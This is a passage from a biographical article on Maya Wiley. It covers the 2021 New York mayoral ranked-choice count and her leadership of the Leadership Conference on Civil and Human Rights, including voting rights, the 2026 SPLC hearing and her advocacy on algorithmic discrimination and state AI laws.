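Both rivals' campaigns then collapsed. In April, a woman accused Stringer of sexually abusing her in 2001. He denied it, and Wiley was among the candidates who called on him to quit the race. Morales's campaign failed amid disputes with its own staff. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Julián Castro, a former housing secretary, endorsed Wiley on June 5, and Senator Elizabeth Warren did so two days later.

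Emerson polls showed Wiley at 9% in late May and 17% on June 7 and 8. The endorsements probably helped, but Morales fell from 7% to 2% over the same period, so some of her voters may have been moving to Wiley anyway. The left united around Wiley less than three weeks before the June 22 primary.

### The count

The 2021 primary was New York's first mayoral primary to use ranked-choice voting, which let each voter rank up to five candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, election officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next remaining choice. They repeat this until two candidates remain. They stop counting a ballot once it ranks none of the remaining candidates.

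Adams received 289,403 first-choice votes (30.7%), Wiley 201,193 (21.4%) and Kathryn Garcia, de Blasio's former sanitation commissioner, 184,463 (19.6%). The table shows the decisive stages of the final count, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Candidate | First choices | Before Yang's elimination | After Yang's elimination | After Wiley's elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 289,000 | 317,000 | 355,000 | 405,000 |
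| Garcia | 184,000 | 224,000 | 267,000 | 397,000 |
| Wiley | 201,000 | 239,000 | 255,000 | – |

Nine candidates were eliminated before Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate. Wiley gained slightly fewer votes from the nine than Garcia did, even though they included Stringer and Morales. She still led Garcia by about 15,500 votes when Yang was eliminated, but he had urged his supporters to rank Garcia second. Garcia gained about 43,000 of his votes, Adams about 37,000 and Wiley only about 15,500. Wiley was then eliminated, about 12,000 votes behind Garcia.

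About 130,000 of Wiley's ballots then went to Garcia and 50,000 to Adams. The other 74,500 or so ranked neither and dropped out of the count. Adams won by 404,513 votes to 397,316, a margin of 7,197. Garcia would have won if a little over a fifth of those 74,500 voters had ranked one of the finalists and split the way Wiley's other voters did. The City noted that Garcia was the only major candidate who campaigned for second and third choices.

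Wiley came closer to the final round than the table suggests. Before the Board of Elections added absentee ballots, she was 347 votes behind Garcia, according to The City's *Eric Adams Declares Victory Over Garcia in NYC Mayoral Primary* (2021). But she would probably have lost the final round to Adams. FairVote's *RCV in New York City* used the ballot records to compare the candidates in pairs, and Adams beat Wiley with 54.89% and Garcia with 50.45%. FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but these percentages come from counting the ballots.

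During the count, The Week's *The capriciousness of ranked choice voting is revealed in NYC* objected that Wiley's supporters could hurt themselves by keeping her ahead of Garcia. Most of them preferred Garcia to Adams, and Garcia was a stronger opponent for him than Wiley was. The objection is sound in principle. The order of elimination made no difference in 2021 because Adams beat both women, but it could have decided who became mayor if Garcia had been slightly stronger against him.

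### The counting error and her response

On June 29 the Board published a first ranked-choice tally that included about 135,000 test ballots, and withdrew it the same night. City Limits reported that staff had failed to clear the test ballots from the system in Queens. Wiley blamed "generations of failures that have gone unaddressed", according to The Daily Beast's *‘Generations of Failures’*. Her campaign, like those of Adams and Garcia, went to court to preserve its right to challenge the result.

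When Adams declared victory on July 6, Wiley called for reform of the Board of Elections and did not concede. She conceded the next day outside the Lucerne, a hotel where the city had angered some neighbours by housing homeless people during the pandemic. She congratulated Adams and said his win had "tremendous meaning" for many New Yorkers, particularly Black people.

Wiley defended the voting system four days after conceding. She had supported its adoption in 2019, according to the Skadden Fellowship Foundation's *Maya Wiley Looks at Advantages*. In *I lost the NYC mayoral race, but women and minorities win* (2021), an article for The Washington Post, she described a woman in Harlem who had not voted in years but intended to vote for her. She argued that candidates like her could bring in such voters, and that this gave them a better chance of winning.

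The City Council results gave her view some support. Women had never held more than 18 of the 51 seats, and in 2021 they won 31, according to The Fulcrum's *With Ranked Choice Voting in NYC, Women Win*. But no incumbent was running for 35 of the seats, which would have helped newcomers under any voting system.

Wiley did not run again, and in 2022 she left city politics to lead the Leadership Conference. In June 2025 she endorsed Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist in the State Assembly, in the Democratic primary for mayor. The left organised earlier than it had in 2021. Mamdani and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, formed an alliance the day before early voting began, according to City & State's *2025 New York City Mayoral Election* (2024), a running list of endorsements. Mamdani won the primary and the general election. During the autumn campaign he proposed ending gifted classes in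 kindergarten, a narrower version of what Wiley's group had recommended six years earlier.

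## Leading the Leadership Conference since 2022

The presidency of the Leadership Conference opened in 2021, when Vanita Gupta left for the Biden administration's Justice Department. Wade Henderson, who had run the coalition from 1996 to 2017, returned as interim president while a 15-member committee looked for a successor. The coalition announced in March 2022 that it had chosen Wiley, and she started on May 2. As of December 2026, she still holds the post.

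Roy Wilkins of the NAACP, the union leader A. Philip Randolph and Arnold Aronson, who worked for a national Jewish organisation, founded the coalition in 1950. Its members are organisations, including the ACLU and LDF, where Wiley had worked as a young lawyer, as well as unions, religious bodies and disability groups. Much of the work is getting them to make the same demand of the same officials.

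Task forces handle particular subjects. The media and telecommunications task force, for example, joined the Leadership Conference's 2023 comments to the White House on national AI policy. Joint letters show how many groups support a demand. In one from 2024, the Leadership Conference, the ACLU, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and 53 other national organisations asked a House committee to postpone work on a privacy bill and restore its civil rights protections. Wiley also testifies before Congress. She became president of both the Leadership Conference and its sister organisation, the Education Fund, which has handled research and public education since 1969.

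The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had more than 230 members and over 110 staff when it hired Wiley. It reported more than 240 members by September 2023 and gave the same figure in 2026. Wiley already had allies among the members. Sherrilyn Ifill, then head of LDF, had known her since they were young lawyers there. Patrick Gaspard, one of the five advisers Wiley had once called agents of the city, now ran a Washington think tank and praised her as "a proven coalition builder".

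In 2023 the University of the District of Columbia's public law school also appointed her to its Rauh Chair, which honors Joseph Rauh, a civil rights lawyer who had been the coalition's counsel.

### Voting rights, from demand to outcome

Ten days after Wiley started, the coalition and 120 other groups wrote to the major social media companies about false claims that mislead voters. They asked the companies to enforce their own rules consistently, act year-round and deal with falsehoods in languages other than English. The coalition, which had no legal power to compel the companies, wrote again in October, shortly before the 2022 midterm elections.

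The campaign mostly failed. In *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Rules*, Wiley (2023) said the platforms had taken no "meaningful steps" on the coalition's requests. In June 2023, YouTube began to allow false claims about the 2020 election, and the coalition asked it to reverse the decision. X, formerly Twitter, had eliminated the team that dealt with disinformation.

Some of her other evidence was weaker. She cited 21,000 job cuts at Meta and an 80% fall in staff at X, but those figures cover all employees, not just content moderators. She also told the senators there had been "progress in addressing voting disinformation in 2022", without saying who had made it. The letters may have contributed, but her testimony does not show whether they did.

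The coalition's larger demand was for Congress to pass the John Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act, which is meant to undo the effects of *Shelby County v. Holder*. In that 2013 decision, the Supreme Court ended the rule that places with a history of discrimination needed federal approval before they changed their voting rules. Wiley told the Senate that 20 states had enacted at least 33 new voting restrictions that were in effect for the 2022 midterms.

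Congress did not pass the bill, and the Court weakened the Voting Rights Act again. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the justices voted 6–3 to strike down a congressional map that had given Louisiana a second majority-Black district. In a statement published by the Leadership Conference, civil rights leaders warned that the ruling would make discriminatory maps harder to challenge.

On December 1, 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, the Leadership Conference and seven other groups asked the party's leaders to pass the John Lewis bill. The reporter Dee Dee Henderson (2026) noted in *Civil Rights Agenda* that the bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has promised that the House will pass a bill to restore the lost protections. But Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, four short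 of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, according to News From The States' *Voting rights, anti-gerrymandering bills on Dem speaker-to-be’s to-do list* (2026).

Federal protection for minority voters is therefore weaker than when Wiley took over. A coalition president does not control Supreme Court rulings, so this is weak evidence of how well she ran the campaign, but it shows how little the coalition could win by lobbying Congress in those years.

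### The Southern Poverty Law Center hearing

In 2023 Wiley asked Congress to press the Justice Department to "continue to aggressively enforce" voting rights law. Under the second Trump administration, the coalition treated the department as an opponent. It fought the appointment of Harmeet Dhillon as head of the department's Civil Rights Division, but the Senate confirmed her in April 2025 by 52 votes to 45. By the spring of 2026 the coalition was also defending one of its members against criminal charges.

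The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) brings civil rights cases and publishes lists of organisations it considers hate groups. It had also paid informants inside violent racist organisations. On April 21, 2026, the Justice Department announced that a grand jury had charged the SPLC with wire fraud, false statements and conspiracy to commit money laundering (Rodriguez, 2026, *House Lawmakers and Top Reporter Question SPLC Credibility Amid DOJ Charges*). Raw Story's *Jim Jordan gets earful from civil rights attorney at hearing* reported 11 counts. The SPLC denied the allegations.

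The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on May 20 titled "Manufacturing Hate". The committee's Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, argued that the SPLC had taken donors' money to fight extremism and spent $3 million of it on extremists. "They ran a scam," he said, according to Rev's transcript, *Southern Poverty Law Center Hearing*. His main example was an informant who, he said, received $270,000 and helped arrange transport to the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, where a man drove his car into counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. Jordan said the SPLC's annual income then rose from $51 million to $133 million.

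The Republicans also complained that the SPLC applied its hate-group label to ordinary conservatives. Tony Perkins, president of the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, described how a gunman wounded its building manager in 2012. The gunman had told investigators that he picked the group from the SPLC's website. Perkins added that banks and technology companies had used the SPLC's labels to decide whom to serve. Carol Swain, a political scientist, said an SPLC spokesman had called her an apologist for white supremacists after she criticised the organisation, and that this had damaged her career.

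Wiley was the only one of the four witnesses to defend the SPLC. Wiley (2026) described the case as part of "a coordinated attack on civil rights non-profits" in her written *Statement of Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*. The administration had already targeted law firms that worked for civil rights groups for free, and then foundations and universities. She suspected that prosecutors cared less about a conviction than about cutting off the SPLC's funding. Common Dreams' *Craven Attempt to Silence Dissent* reported that in April she had called the pressure on civil rights groups "the most coordinated assault on our sector since COINTELPRO". COINTELPRO was the FBI's secret campaign against political groups, including civil rights organisations, in the 1950s and 1960s.

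She argued that the government had known about the informant programme and used what it produced. The programme had helped to convict a man who planned to bomb a synagogue in Las Vegas, and the SPLC had warned the FBI about possible violence before Charlottesville. She wrote that accusing the SPLC of manufacturing hate made as much sense as accusing police departments that use informants of "manufacturing crime".

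This answers the general charge that anyone who pays an extremist is promoting extremism, but not the specific allegation that the SPLC paid one of the rally's organisers and directed his racist posts. A police force whose informant helped to organise a crime would face hard questions too. Wiley left the criminal charges to the SPLC's lawyers, in whom she had "complete confidence", but said that over a dozen donors were happy with how the SPLC had spent their money. That helps rebut the claim that it cheated donors, but is less relevant to the allegation that it lied to a bank about the accounts it used to pay informants.

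Her accusation of coordination has better support, because the same administration had acted against a series of organisations that opposed it. She also argued that Trump had not tried to hide his motives. But a prosecution can be politically motivated and still be based on facts, so neither side's main argument disproves the other's.

Wiley said less about the labels. When Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, asked whether she thought Swain was a racist, she said that she did not know her and had not read her work. The closest she came to conceding the point was in her opening remarks, when she told the committee that it did not have to agree with all of the SPLC's strategies. She objected that Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard had stopped customers from giving to the SPLC because of an indictment rather than a conviction. Perkins had also complained about financial companies cutting off a lawful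 organisation because of someone else's accusation.

The SPLC belongs to Wiley's coalition, so she was not a neutral witness. That July, the Leadership Conference (2026) listed Bryan Fair, the SPLC's interim chief executive, on its letterhead alongside the leaders of other member groups. On the day of the hearing, the Leadership Conference (2026), Nonprofits Together and 442 other organisations sent Congress a letter condemning the charges. The committee scheduled a second hearing for June 9, with Fair as a witness.

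### Algorithmic discrimination and the 2023 meetings

Wiley came to the coalition with a long interest in technology from her broadband work at City Hall and the Digital Equity Laboratory. The coalition had itself worked on technology issues for more than a decade. The public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI a priority in Washington, and in the summer and autumn of 2023 officials repeatedly invited her to speak about it.

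On July 12 she was one of ten leaders of advocacy groups and unions who met Vice President Kamala Harris. According to theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Wiley warned that AI could widen existing gaps by race, income and gender. She cited a study of health care software that was biased against Black patients because of how it used their past visits to the doctor. This is algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decision systems cause unequal treatment or outcomes for protected groups. A program that treats few visits as a sign of good health will underestimate how ill people are when they have had trouble getting care. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the program doesn't record a patient's race. Wiley had spent twelve years at the Center for Social Inclusion describing harms of this kind.

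Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, pointed out that many of the practices were already illegal. Wiley agreed that the government should enforce existing law, including Title VI, which she had relied on in the St. Luke's case. But she also wanted companies to find and fix problems before they released their systems. "We'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are," she said. Her experience in the St. Luke's case supports this, since the plaintiffs had sued too late. A patient whom software has ranked too low may never find out that they have a reason to sue.

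Nine days later, the Biden administration announced that leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments. In The Leadership Conference's *AI Companies’ Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023), Wiley responded that the technology needed "real oversight, transparency and accountability".

That September the coalition and its Education Fund launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which combines research, education and lobbying. On September 13 Wiley attended the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting for senators held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Haddad (2023), in *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, reports that she was one of four advocates among the 24 guests, who included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

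Two weeks later, on September 27, she testified about AI and elections before the Senate Rules Committee. She supported the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would make political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban materially deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. She also asked Congress to have the Department of Homeland Security train election officials to recognise AI abuses.

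For AI in general, she wanted safe systems, continuous checks for discrimination and privacy protection by default. She also wanted people to know when an organisation is using AI and to be able to opt out and reach a human. These demands closely match the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. The Blueprint was not binding, so she was in effect asking Congress to turn it into law.

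Her evidence on elections was mainly examples of individual fakes. In one, a candidate for mayor of Chicago appeared to make light of police killings. A misleading post with an AI-generated video of President Biden announcing a military draft had more than 8 million views. These cases show that people were already using the technology to deceive voters, but not how many voters believed the fakes or changed their votes because of them.

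### The fight over state AI laws

Congress moved slowly on AI legislation. When Schumer's group published its plan in May 2024, Wiley welcomed it as a beginning but said in a statement that the country needed "a powerful set of preventive guardrails", The Hill reported. That December, in The Leadership Conference's *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), she said faulty AI had denied people health care, rejected their mortgages and put them in jail for crimes they did not commit.

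Some states passed their own AI laws in the meantime. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the proposal. Attempts to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In a Leadership Conference statement (2025), Wiley called the policy "another free pass for tech companies" and cited the Senate vote.

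The best argument against her position is that state laws differ, so a company that sells hiring software across the country may face a different definition of discrimination and a different audit in each state. Large companies can afford the lawyers more easily than start-ups can, and the strictest state may end up setting the rules for everyone.

The coalition also wants a national standard, provided that it protects people. In August 2026 the Center and seven allied groups called a Senate committee's work on several technology bills a "missed opportunity" and asked for enforceable federal law that requires transparency and protects against discrimination (The Leadership Conference, *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, 2026). The disagreement is therefore about what should happen until Congress passes such a law. Removing state protections first would leave people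 with only the older civil rights laws, which Wiley considers too slow. Keeping the state protections means that companies must deal with conflicting rules until Congress agrees, which could take years. The 99 to 1 vote shows that senators disliked one attempt to override the states, but it does not show that companies can easily comply with the patchwork of state rules.

The Center's staff now write much of the detailed policy. In September 2025 its vice president, Montoya-Boyer (2025), sent a House subcommittee a letter about overriding state laws. The letter asked for independent audits and limits on data collection. The Center also addresses companies. In July 2025 the Leadership Conference (2025) was promoting its Innovation Framework, which guides businesses that invest in, build or use AI on how to protect civil rights.

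*Our Tech, Our Future*, the Center's September 2026 report by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, lists the Center's current priorities as AI and privacy; voting and online platform accountability; and broadband access. In their December letter to the Democratic leaders, the coalition and its allies also asked for independent audits of AI systems, a right to sue for people harmed by those systems, and local control over where companies build data centres.
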